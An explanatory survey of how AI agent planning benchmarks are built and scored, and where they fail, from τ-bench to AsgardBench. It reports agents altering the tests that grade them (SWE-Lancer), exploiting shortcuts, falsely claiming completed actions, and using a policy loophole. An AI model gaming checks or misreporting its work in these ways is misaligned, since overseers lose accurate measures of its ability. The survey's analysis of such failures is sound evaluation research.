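GPT-4o was the best model in the 2024 tests, passing 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's retail score fell by only 4.4 points, so common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it passed. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline tasks therefore seemed a better test of planning within stated rules.

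### An agent that did nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench with an agent that ended every conversation immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, and the checker doesn't look for particular words in the reply.

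On the 50 airline tasks, the idle agent passed 19 and beat GPT-4o. The top agents on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which used o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each passed 28 (56%). Between nine and 28 of those passes came from the 31 tasks that the idle agent failed, but the score doesn't show exactly how many.

An agent that tries to help can still fail these 19 tasks. Without the policy, GPT-4o passed only about five airline tasks, so it must have failed most of the 19, presumably by making changes that the policy forbids. Refusing such a request is a real ability, but an agent gets the same mark whether it read the policy and refused, gave up, or crashed. The crafting benchmark Plancraft avoided this by making the agent choose an explicit "impossible" action.

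### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues turned this and similar findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which divides validity into two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can succeed at the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is meant to test.
- **Outcome validity:** the checker reports success if, and only if, the agent has succeeded.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, lacked task validity because agents could alter the tests that graded their work and score 100% without completing a single job. Apple's river-crossing puzzles that had no solution also lacked task validity, but for the opposite reason, because even the most capable agent would fail them.

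One task in WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, shows poor outcome validity. It asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the language model judging the task accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. TravelPlanner has a similar risk when a model converts itineraries before scoring.

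The idle agent's 38% could count as a failure of either task validity or outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues present it as a failure of task validity, because the agent has no knowledge of airline tickets. Yet when they scored τ-bench item by item, the benchmark satisfied all ten items for task validity and failed four of the eight that applied to outcome validity. If the agent only has to leave the database unchanged, doing nothing is a success and the task is too easy. But if it has to tell the customer that the request is not allowed, the checker is wrong to pass an agent that does nothing, and the benchmark's developers could fix the problem by checking the reply as well.

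Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Some of these flaws lowered scores. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks, and one agent's score on that part was 28 points too low.

### A permitted route marked as a failure

τ-bench could also mark a legitimate solution wrong. Its successor, τ²-bench, kept the retail and airline tasks and, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that the model failed some airline tasks by finding a solution that the designers had not expected.

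The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets passengers pay to move to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. When a customer with a basic economy ticket asked for a different flight, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out that it could upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight. The checker accepted only a refusal, so it marked the task as failed.

This was correct planning, because the policy allowed each action when the agent took it and the customer got the new flight. Anthropic nevertheless calls the route a loophole, because the policy was meant to prevent such changes, and found that the model stopped using it once the policy stated that purpose explicitly. The agent should have passed if the score measures planning within written rules, though failing it is defensible if the score measures whether it respects a company's intentions.

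The designers' intentions were also unclear. Anthropic lists cancelling the ticket and booking a new one as another loophole, but Yao and colleagues' own example of a good response to such a customer is to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. They tried to ensure that each task had only one possible outcome by running a GPT-4-turbo agent on it and rewording the customer's instruction until they saw no ambiguity. That method can miss routes that GPT-4-turbo doesn't find.

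Anthropic corrected this and other errors in the airline tasks and tested three models on both versions.

| Model | Original airline tasks (%) | Corrected airline tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 87.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0 | 77.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied on the original tasks but were about ten points apart on the corrected ones, where Claude Opus 4.1 caught up with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic corrected the tasks while evaluating its own models, which is a reason for some caution, although it submitted the corrections to the benchmark's developers. It advises against using the original airline section to compare models.

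Both errors occur when the checker requires an unchanged database, because it then passes an agent that does nothing and fails one that finds a legal way to help.

### Succeeding every time

A company that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in each attempt with probability p, then for that task

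pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time passes four attempts in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The older measure pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. For this agent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

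estimated pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if four of five runs succeed, then both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

The average pass^8 also depends on how an agent's successes are distributed across tasks. GPT-4o passed about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, and its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

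An agent can earn a high pass^k on a badly designed task. The idle agent behaves the same way in every trial, so its airline score is 38% for any k.

### Checking records and side effects over 20 runs

Li, Ko and colleagues developed ThinkingBox largely at Microsoft and describe it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). It combines repeated runs with a stricter check of the outcome. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, who reveals some facts only when the agent asks for them. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records.

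Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room away from the lifts. An agent might look up the booking and tell the guest it has added the request when it hasn't. To pass, the agent must add the preference to the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution. The checker compares all the records with the expected ones, so an unwanted change also fails the task. A language model separately judges whether the agent said the room was subject to availability.

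The checker normally ignores the order of the agent's actions. Microsoft explains that a test that required a fixed order would fail an agent that looked at the ticket before the booking, or that repeated a search after a temporary error. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses a similar method for 224 tasks with workplace software. It compares snapshots of the whole environment taken before and after each run to detect changes to unrelated records.

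Checking only the outcome can miss policy violations, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge for τ-bench. An agent can issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the expected state. A validator would reject the return if the customer's confirmation were one of its preconditions.

Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times with each model. The table shows four of the results. GPT-5.4's figure for all 20 attempts comes from Microsoft's account.

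| Model | Success in a single attempt (%) | Success in all 20 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 25.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are nearly tied on single attempts, but Claude Opus 5 solves almost twice as many tasks in all 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks in all 20 attempts, failed 45 in all 20, and passed the other 334 at least once but not every time. It could evidently find a solution to most of those 334 tasks, so a low pass^20 means that a model doesn't use its planning ability consistently, and is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

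Li and colleagues also assigned each failed run to one main category. Averaged across models, 80% of failures fell under "tool usage", where the agent did not recover from an error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In 10% the agent made the wrong change, in 7% it left the customer's request unresolved, and in 3% it never attempted the necessary change.

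The largest category is too broad to identify planning failures because it includes both unmet preconditions, which may come from a bad plan, and unsuccessful searches, which may come from a misspelt name. ThinkingBox is a good test of whether an agent completes tasks reliably, but a much weaker test of whether poor planning causes its failures.

### An audit of 2,385 recorded runs

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. The language model GPT-5.5 read the record of each run and checked whether the test had exposed a shortcut, whether the agent had used it, and whether the result had received undeserved credit. A faulty checker could also give undeserved credit without any action by the agent. On 53 hand-labelled runs, 94% of the cases GPT-5.5 flagged were real, and it found 76% of the real cases.

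The audit found undeserved credit in 331 of 494 runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and in 24 of 36 runs (66.7%) on AutoLab. The rate was 21.7% or lower in the other groups of runs, and five of them had no cases.

The audit's Frontier Science sample contained only the 494 of 960 runs that had passed. This sample supplied 331 of all 431 cases, and without it the overall rate is about 5%. Five of the other groups contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't represent the benchmarks as a whole.

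Shao and colleagues measure score inflation with what they call the Mislead gap:

gap = score obtained with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

Shao and colleagues could calculate how much a known flaw inflated scores in only five cases. The inflation ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, on a scale where 1 is full marks. The largest figure came from a checker that gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest came from science problems whose solutions agents could find in published papers. Runs that closely matched the published source averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. Two of the five cases came from another benchmark's developers, and one was a probe that Shao and colleagues built themselves. The five figures can't be averaged into an estimate for benchmarks in general.

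The 15 benchmarks cover software repair, web research, scientific problems and similar work. Some of this work involves planning among many other things, but none of the benchmarks was designed to test planning, so the audit's rates can't be applied to PlanBench or TravelPlanner. Planning tests could still have the same kinds of flaw. In the probe, a program listed the items of a problem in an order that gave away part of the answer, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. A Blocksworld generator would have a similar flaw if it always listed the blocks in the order they are stacked in the goal.

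### How much of a score comes from the harness

An agent can also earn a good score because its harness does the difficult part. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in the team's own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to download every page of a set of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

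The harness itself retried failed downloads, fetched the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the records. The scorer checked only the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, so a set of invented records scored as high as the correct set. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a scorer that checked the records but kept the old harness, all the models tied. When they also left the decisions to the models, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two older open models.

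They also tested τ-bench with the four harnesses that come with it. The same model's score varied by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 depending on the harness, and the ranking of the models changed. The harness has also made a large difference to scores on programming benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro with two harnesses.

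Most comparisons of this kind rest on one run per harness, so part of the difference may be chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) also reran the same harness to measure how much outcomes vary by chance. They tested seven models in three widely used programming harnesses. On 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run with the same harness.

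On a larger set of 447 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons. Among the exceptions, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it was 14 points ahead of one of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also reports small differences between harnesses overall, based on three models in three harnesses. Differences between harnesses explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 32% for tasks.

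*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), the study closest to planning under a written policy, tested four models on banking conduct rules. Averaged over the models, five harnesses scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). With 156 cases for each combination of model and harness, the evidence that harness effects differ between models falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

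These results are compatible if the size of the effect depends on what the harness changes. Liu and Han's three harnesses all give the model the whole task and let it decide what to do. The effect was much larger in ComtradeBench, where the harness made the decisions, and in ALFWorld, where it supplied information about the environment. A harness that changes what the model knows or decides should also have a larger effect on planning benchmarks, although nobody has yet run Liu and Han's comparison on a planning test.

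### Controls for a planning test

The easiest safeguard is to run a few agents that can't plan, such as one that does nothing, one that chooses legal actions at random, and one that declares every task impossible. If the harness makes decisions, the developers should also run it with a simple script in place of the model. They should report all these scores next to the models' scores, because 56% is weaker evidence of planning when an agent that does nothing gets 38%. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only one reported a result for a trivial agent.

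A test also needs a reference planner, such as Fast Downward for PDDL tasks or OmniBot for BabyAI. Its plans should go through the same harness and checker as the models' plans. If the checker rejects a correct plan, the test is faulty.

A plan that passes the checker proves that a task is solvable. Proving that a task has no solution is harder, because a planner can run out of time even when a solution exists. The proof requires a complete search or a mathematical argument, like the one that established which river crossings are possible. For the airline tasks, developers could write the policy as preconditions and search for any sequence of permitted actions that gives the customer the forbidden result. Such a search could have found the cabin upgrade before any model did.

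Developers can guard against memorised answers by using a program to generate new instances from a random seed, as Corrêa and colleagues did for their 360 planning tasks. Zhang and colleagues caution that models may still learn the generator's regularities, so developers also need to vary its settings and, occasionally, the rules of the domain.

Finally, each model needs repeated runs in an unchanged harness, on enough tasks to detect the differences that matter. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks has only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points, while one on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. The airline section of τ-bench has 50 tasks, close to the smaller of these sizes.

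## Long plans under shared limits of time and money (2026)

TravelPlanner requires a daily plan but not a timetable. Three benchmarks from 2026 test longer or more detailed plans, in which many choices use up the same money, hours or storage space. DeepPlanning covers trips and shopping, TREK covers trips, and AstroReason-Bench covers satellite scheduling.

### Local and global constraints

A request for a hotel with a washing machine is a local constraint. A budget for the whole trip is a global constraint, under which a late choice can invalidate an early one. DeepPlanning (Zhang et al.) includes a sample plan in which three people travel from Hefei to Nanjing for two days.

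The sample plan costs 2,923 yuan, including 882 each for the hotel and a birthday dinner. If the group had only 2,700 yuan, an agent that booked the hotel first and chose the dinner last would discover the shortfall only when choosing the dinner, and might have to change the hotel.

Time works the same way. The plan puts the Nanjing Museum on the second morning, with lunch 240 metres away. If the museum were closed that day, the agent would have to move the visit to the first day, which is already full, and rearrange the meals and taxi rides around it.

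Global constraints make a search necessary. Suppose a trip involves seven choices with five options each. An agent can check the local constraints by looking at the 35 options one at a time. But there are 5⁷, or 78,125, ways to combine the options, and the total cost depends on all seven choices. A solver can avoid trying every combination by dropping a partial plan once the money spent plus the cost of the cheapest remaining options exceeds the budget. An agent that doesn't look ahead may not discover that its plan is over budget until it has made every choice.

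### Tasks built backwards from a solution

DeepPlanning has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. In the travel tasks, the agent has nine search tools and must write a minute-by-minute schedule with a price for every item. In the shopping tasks, it has 15 tools and must fill a cart with the requested products at the lowest total price. The agent can make up to 400 tool calls per task.

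Zhang and colleagues build each task backwards:

1. A program draws a skeleton from the database, such as two cities and a date, or a set of clothes for a spring trip.
2. It adds the user's constraints, such as a flight after 7:00 or a product rated above 4.7.
3. It adds constraints that the request will not mention. An attraction may be closed on the planned day, or a flight may have two seats left for a party of four.
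4. It adjusts the database until exactly one best solution remains.
5. A language model turns the constraints into a conversational request, which human experts check and revise.

The hidden constraints in the third step are world constraints, which the agent can find only by looking up the right record. The prompt gives the general rules. For travel, these include leaving time for boarding, staying within opening hours and not repeating a restaurant. Agents in TravelPlanner had to guess some rules of this kind, so a low score in DeepPlanning is better evidence of poor planning than a low score in TravelPlanner.

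In the travel tasks, code checks each plan on 21 points in eight areas, such as opening hours and the accuracy of the total cost. The commonsense score is the share of the eight areas where the plan has no faults. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets all the user's requirements and 0 otherwise, and the composite score is the average of the two. Full-plan accuracy, which DeepPlanning calls case accuracy, requires both scores to be perfect. As in TravelPlanner, a language model first converts the itinerary into structured data, so a conversion error could change the result.

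### A dearer jacket that makes a cheaper cart

The shopping prompt describes two kinds of coupon. One takes 200 yuan off every 1,200 spent across the whole cart, and the other takes 60 yuan off every 400 spent on a single brand. Shoppers may combine them, but the discount from a brand coupon counts against the threshold for the cart coupon.

Suppose a user has one coupon of each kind and needs running shoes and a jacket. The only suitable shoes cost 700 yuan. The two suitable jackets, both from another brand, cost 480 and 520 yuan.

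| | Cheaper jacket (yuan) | Dearer jacket (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Shoes and jacket | 1,180 | 1,220 |
| With the brand coupon only | 1,120 | 1,160 |
| With the cart coupon only | Below the threshold | 1,020 |
| Lowest price | 1,120 | 1,020 |

Choosing the jacket that costs 40 yuan more makes the cart 100 yuan cheaper. An agent that picks the cheapest suitable product for each item will miss this saving. An agent that chooses the more expensive jacket but applies the brand coupon first will also miss it, because the coupon brings the total down to 1,160 yuan, which is too low for the larger discount.

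The prompt states that a more expensive item can lower the final price, but agents still have to compare whole carts. DeepPlanning then checks the products in the cart against those in the single correct solution. By that definition, an agent that chose the right jacket but the wrong coupon would still pass.

### High composite scores, few perfect trips

In the original results, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort had the best composite travel score, 85.8 out of 100, but got only 35.0% of trips wholly right. Most of that gap follows from the arithmetic of joint constraints. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the commonsense areas and met all the user's requirements on 83.3% of trips. If those results were independent, and each of the eight areas had the same pass rate, about 31% of trips would be perfect:

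0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 0.31

Zhang and colleagues updated the leaderboard in March 2026, with the scores averaged over four runs.

| Model | Reasoning | Composite travel score | Trips wholly right (%) | Carts wholly right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Maximum | 83.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 85.8 | 35.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 42.1 | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 75.1 | 22.7 | 51.4 |
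| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 63.1 | 6.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | On | 76.2 | 25.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | Off | 81.6 | 26.3 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 62.4 | 5.9 | 61.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower composite score than GPT-5.2 but got far more trips wholly right. GPT-5.2 made mistakes on most trips, but the figures imply that its failed trips had faults in an average of 1.4 of the eight commonsense areas, compared with 2.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The composite score therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order for someone who wants a trip they can actually take.

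Switching reasoning off nearly eliminated GPT-5.2's perfect trips and cut Claude Opus 4.5's from 22.7% to 6.7%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.5's shopping results. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5 made slightly fewer tool calls per trip (72.9 instead of 79.5), so its gain did not come from searching more. Qwen-3.5-Plus did slightly better with reasoning off, so the benefit may not be general.

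To find out why plans failed, Zhang and colleagues labelled the faults in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping. A run could have several faults. Global failures were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. Breaches of unstated local constraints, such as booking four people onto a flight with two seats left, came next, with 86 in travel and 21 in shopping. Some runs skipped a necessary search or misreported a fact, such as giving a price of 100 yuan as 150.

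The global category includes overlapping activities and missed coupon combinations, but also repetitive restaurant choices, which have nothing to do with a shared budget. The labels also describe faults rather than their causes. For example, two activities may overlap because the agent never looked up the journey between them. The count is therefore good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 most often went wrong at the level of the whole plan, but weaker evidence that it searched badly among options it knew about.

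Shopping scores depend heavily on the answer key because only one cart counts as correct. The March update changed several shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers. Between the two versions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 61.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy without reasoning rose from 10.6% to 38.0%. These uneven gains suggest that something besides the corrected answers also changed. Small gaps between models on the shopping tasks are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

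### Trips with reference answers that score full marks

*TREK* addresses the problem of faulty answer keys by running its reference answers through its own checker. Of its 800 tasks, 533 have a solution and 267 provably do not. Each solvable task comes with an itinerary that scores full marks, and each unsolvable task comes with a refusal that names the right cause. Ten PhD researchers and five people from the travel industry rated the itineraries for realism and practicality, with an average score of 4.25 out of 5.

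The 212,530 records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars are synthetic. This lets a program calculate the cheapest valid plan for each trip and set the budget from its cost. About half of the feasible trips have a budget 2% to 10% above that cost, and the rest have a budget 35% to 80% above it. Agents submit a structured plan, so scoring doesn't require a language model.

The checker also needs a rule for how long a journey takes. For two places d kilometres apart, the minimum time in minutes is the shorter of a road journey and a flight:

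t(d) = min(max(45, 15 + d), 180 + 60d ÷ 700)

Travel between two places takes at least 115 minutes if they are 100 kilometres apart and at least 240 minutes if they are 700 kilometres apart. Agents can call a free tool that uses the formula behind these minimums, in addition to 15 paid calls for searching and submitting the plan.

GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the feasible trips. The median across the 15 models was 6.6%, and the lowest score was zero. The table shows how often four of the models passed each check, as a percentage of the tasks that the check applies to.

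| Check | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan includes everything requested | 87.2 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 40.3 |
| Every booking exists in the database | 94.9 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 60.0 |
| Bookings meet the traveller's unstated needs | 46.3 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 8.8 |
| The destination is right (one city) | 99.6 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 74.9 |
| No destination is missing (several cities) | 90.4 | 90.1 | 93.3 | 52.8 |
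| The trip fits the budget | 94.7 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 43.3 |
| Visits fit the opening hours | 94.6 | 83.1 | 89.9 | 36.0 |
| There is enough time for each journey | 86.7 | 49.3 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| The agent judges correctly whether the trip is possible | 95.6 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 52.0 |
| **Feasible trips wholly right** | **46.2** | **17.1** | **4.9** | **0.4** |

Journey times give the clearest evidence about planning, because the agent can look up exactly how long each journey takes. Qwen3-Next-80B looked them up on 95.6% of tasks but still left too little time for at least one journey in 93.8% of its plans. DeepSeek-V3.2 did well on most other checks but failed this one 85.4% of the time.

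The budget caused fewer problems, even though it is the standard example of a global constraint. The search tools can sort flights and hotels by price, so an agent can often stay within the limit by taking the cheapest options. Staying within the limit becomes harder if the agent must also satisfy the traveller's unstated needs.

### Unstated needs: planning or guessing?

Each request may name up to three of 13 types of traveller, such as "with pets" or "elderly travelers". The prompt instructs agents to work out the concrete needs that each type implies. The checker has a fixed list of facilities for each type, which the agents never see. For someone with pets, a hotel must offer at least one of pet-friendly rooms, pet rest areas, pet beds or durable flooring.

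A sensible agent could work out most of that list, but other items are harder to predict. For an elderly traveller, an attraction must have wheelchair rental or places to rest. Ramps and lifts are listed only for disabled travellers, so a museum listed with ramps and lifts but neither wheelchair rental nor seating would fail for an elderly traveller. A photographer's rental car needs "remote shooting support". *TREK* cites surveys as evidence that such groups of travellers exist, but says its designers chose the specific facilities themselves.

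Each booking needs only one matching facility, which makes the test more lenient, but the plan needs a match for every combination of traveller type, booking type and city. A trip with two types of traveller, and a hotel and an attraction in each of two cities, needs eight matches. An agent that found each match 90% of the time would find all eight on 43% of such trips. GPT-5.6's 46.3% is therefore compatible with good guesses about individual needs.

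The score combines the agent's ability to guess what the list contains, search for places that offer those things, and fit those places into the budget and timetable. Only the last is clearly planning under a global constraint. To separate these abilities, researchers could put the list in the prompt and rerun the same trips. If most failures disappeared, guessing the list would have been the main obstacle. In one of the TravelPlanner experiments, telling GPT-4 the hidden rules nearly doubled its accuracy on one set of trips. Researchers could also compare trips with tight and generous budgets, because a lack of money should matter only when the budget is tight.

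The unstated needs don't explain all of GPT-5.6's failures. Its other results imply that, if those needs had not counted, it would have got about 53% to 86% of the feasible trips fully right, depending on how much its other faults overlapped. The 46.2% fairly measures how often GPT-5.6 satisfied the checker, but it understates how often it made a workable plan.

### Refusing impossible trips

The 267 infeasible trips fall into three equal groups. In the first, the request includes a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist. In the second, a required journey, such as Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France, has no direct flight. In the third, the budget is below the lowest possible cost. An agent passes only if it refuses and names the right cause.

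GPT-5.6 did this on 97.0% of the infeasible trips, and the median model on 84.3%. An agent that refused every trip and always gave the budget as the reason would score 33.3%, more than Nova-2-Lite (28.8%) and Qwen3-Next-80B (23.2%), but it would fail every feasible trip. GPT-5.6's figures imply that it misjudged about 27 of the 533 feasible trips, or 5%.

These results are far better than those of o1-preview, which recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks in 2024. But *TREK* gives agents much more help. Its prompt lists the three possible causes and explains how to check whether a hotel exists, since a general search may not show it. An agent needs only one well-chosen search to identify two of the three causes.

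An impossible budget is a harder test, because the agent has to establish that every possible plan costs too much, not just its own. GPT-5.6 missed only eight infeasible trips in total, so it handled at least 81 of the 89 budget cases correctly. It could do this by adding up the cheapest options, without searching every combination. The benchmark has no trips that are impossible only because several limits conflict, such as opening hours and flight times. Its designers suggest adding opening-hour conflicts.

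### Agents against specialised solvers

*AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with conventional scheduling programs on five kinds of space mission, a comparison that neither travel benchmark makes. Four use real satellite orbits over four days, and the fifth involves dividing antenna time on the Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft.

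The satellites have limited energy and storage. Taking a picture uses storage, and sending it to a ground station frees the space. A simple program that gave pictures priority over transmissions filled the storage early and completed only 32% of the required mapping. Each picture was possible when the program scheduled it, but together they left too little storage for later ones.

Wang and colleagues tested six models on five cases of each kind of mission. The agents could write and run Python code and had up to two hours per case. The table shows the best agent and the best conventional program for each kind of mission.

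| Mission | Measure | Best conventional program | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna time | Unmet requests (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.53 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Repeated monitoring | Average gap between visits (lower is better) | 13.65 hours | 18.83 hours (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Covering a region | Area covered | 3% | 11% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Stereo images | Targets with a valid pair of pictures | 0% | 18% (Qwen3 Coder) |
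| Communication links | Time with a working link | 0% | 7% (Kat Coder Pro) |

The measure for antenna time penalises uneven sharing. If U is the share of a mission's request that goes unmet and M is the number of missions, then

score = √(sum of U² ÷ M)

Suppose three missions request equal antenna time and the network can supply two-thirds of the total. The score is 0.33 if each mission loses a third of its request, and 0.58 if one mission gets nothing and the others get everything. Every agent left at least one mission with no antenna time, while the conventional integer-programming solver left its worst-served mission with 67% of its request unmet.

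Wang and colleagues conclude that specialised solvers do better than agents on tasks that need exhaustive search, while agents can adapt to unfamiliar problems. The antenna-time results support the claim about solvers well, although earlier work gave the solver about 20 hours. The monitoring result is stronger evidence. The winning program on that task was an untuned version of simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse schedule to avoid getting stuck. It had only about 20 minutes, so extra tuning or running time is unlikely to explain its lead over all six agents.

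The evidence for the second half is weaker. The programs that scored zero on stereo images were equally untuned, and they chose pictures one at a time even though only matching pairs count. A program written to choose pairs might have done much better. The best agent also differs from mission to mission, so the table combines the strengths of four models. With five cases each, some of those wins may be luck. The models were mostly small or mid-sized, and Wang and colleagues expect larger ones to do better.

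Some failures came from misunderstanding the problem. To link two distant ground stations, most agents looked for a single satellite in view of both stations, which the curvature of the Earth rules out. When DeepSeek V3.2 found none, it declared the task infeasible. Kat Coder Pro relayed the signal through several satellites and established a link in two of its five cases. DeepSeek had ruled out only one way of doing the task, so a benchmark should check the stated reason for a refusal.

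In the regional task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose strips of the Bay of Bengal to photograph before checking where the satellites would pass. The strips ran in arbitrary directions, and the model covered none of the area. Wang and colleagues repeated the case with a separate planning phase and a hint to think about how to divide the region. The model then reasoned that the satellites fly roughly north to south and lined the strips up with their paths, which raised coverage to 8%. It still didn't use the tool that would have shown the actual paths.

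## Constraints discovered only by acting (2026)

The satellite agents could have looked up the flight paths before they planned, but in three other benchmarks from 2026, the agent cannot look up the fact that will make its plan fail. AsgardBench hides the condition of objects in a simulated home until the agent sees them. AdaPlanBench hides missing tools and the user's dislikes until a plan conflicts with them. ARC-AGI-3 hides both the rules and the goal of a game.

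To revise a plan (replanning), an agent has to notice that one of its assumptions was wrong, work out which remaining steps relied on it, and replace them while keeping to the goals and limits that still apply. PlanBench's replanning test covered only the last of these abilities, because its prompt stated what had changed. An agent that writes good first plans may still keep following an outdated one, or fix one step in a way that breaks another.

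How much the agent must work out for itself depends on the feedback. Suppose it tries to clean a mug and fails. If the harness reports only "failure", the agent has to find the cause: the mug may not be in the sink, the tap may be off, or the agent may not be holding a sponge. If the message adds that the mug must be in the sink, the agent knows what to do next without looking at the mug or thinking about the rules, so the test misses part of what it is meant to measure.

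### A dirty mug and a full sink

In *AsgardBench*, Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) tried to keep such help to a minimum. Their 108 tasks take place in kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms in AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator. The agent sees pictures of the room but doesn't have to walk around or grip anything. The command "FIND Mug" puts it in front of the mug, and "PUT Cabinet" picks a cabinet with enough space.

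At every turn, the agent gets its current view, the view before its last action, its previous plan and a list of past actions marked "success" or "failure". It then writes a complete new plan, and the harness carries out only the first step. The benchmark is therefore closed-loop, but it also records a full plan at each turn.

In one task, the agent must drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away.

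1. The first plan is to find the mug, pick it up, put it in the coffee machine, make the coffee, drink it and go to the sink. The harness carries out "FIND Mug".
2. The new picture shows that the mug is dirty, and a dirty mug can't go into the coffee machine. The agent now plans to take the mug to the sink, fetch the sponge, turn on the tap and clean the mug first. Over the next two turns, it picks up the mug and finds the sink.
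3. The picture of the sink shows a wine bottle and a potato in it, and the tap won't run while there is food in the sink. The agent can hold only one thing at a time, so it plans to put the mug on the counter, move the bottle and the potato, and then come back to the mug.

Both revisions have to keep the original goals. The agent still has to make and drink the coffee, and then wash the mug a second time.

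AsgardBench's prompt gives the agent all the rules it needs. It states that food blocks the tap, lists the five steps of washing up, and includes three worked examples, one of which is a coffee-mug task. The agent has to discover only the condition and position of the objects. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent notices a fact and applies a stated rule to it, and gives little evidence of how an agent would cope in a home with unfamiliar rules.

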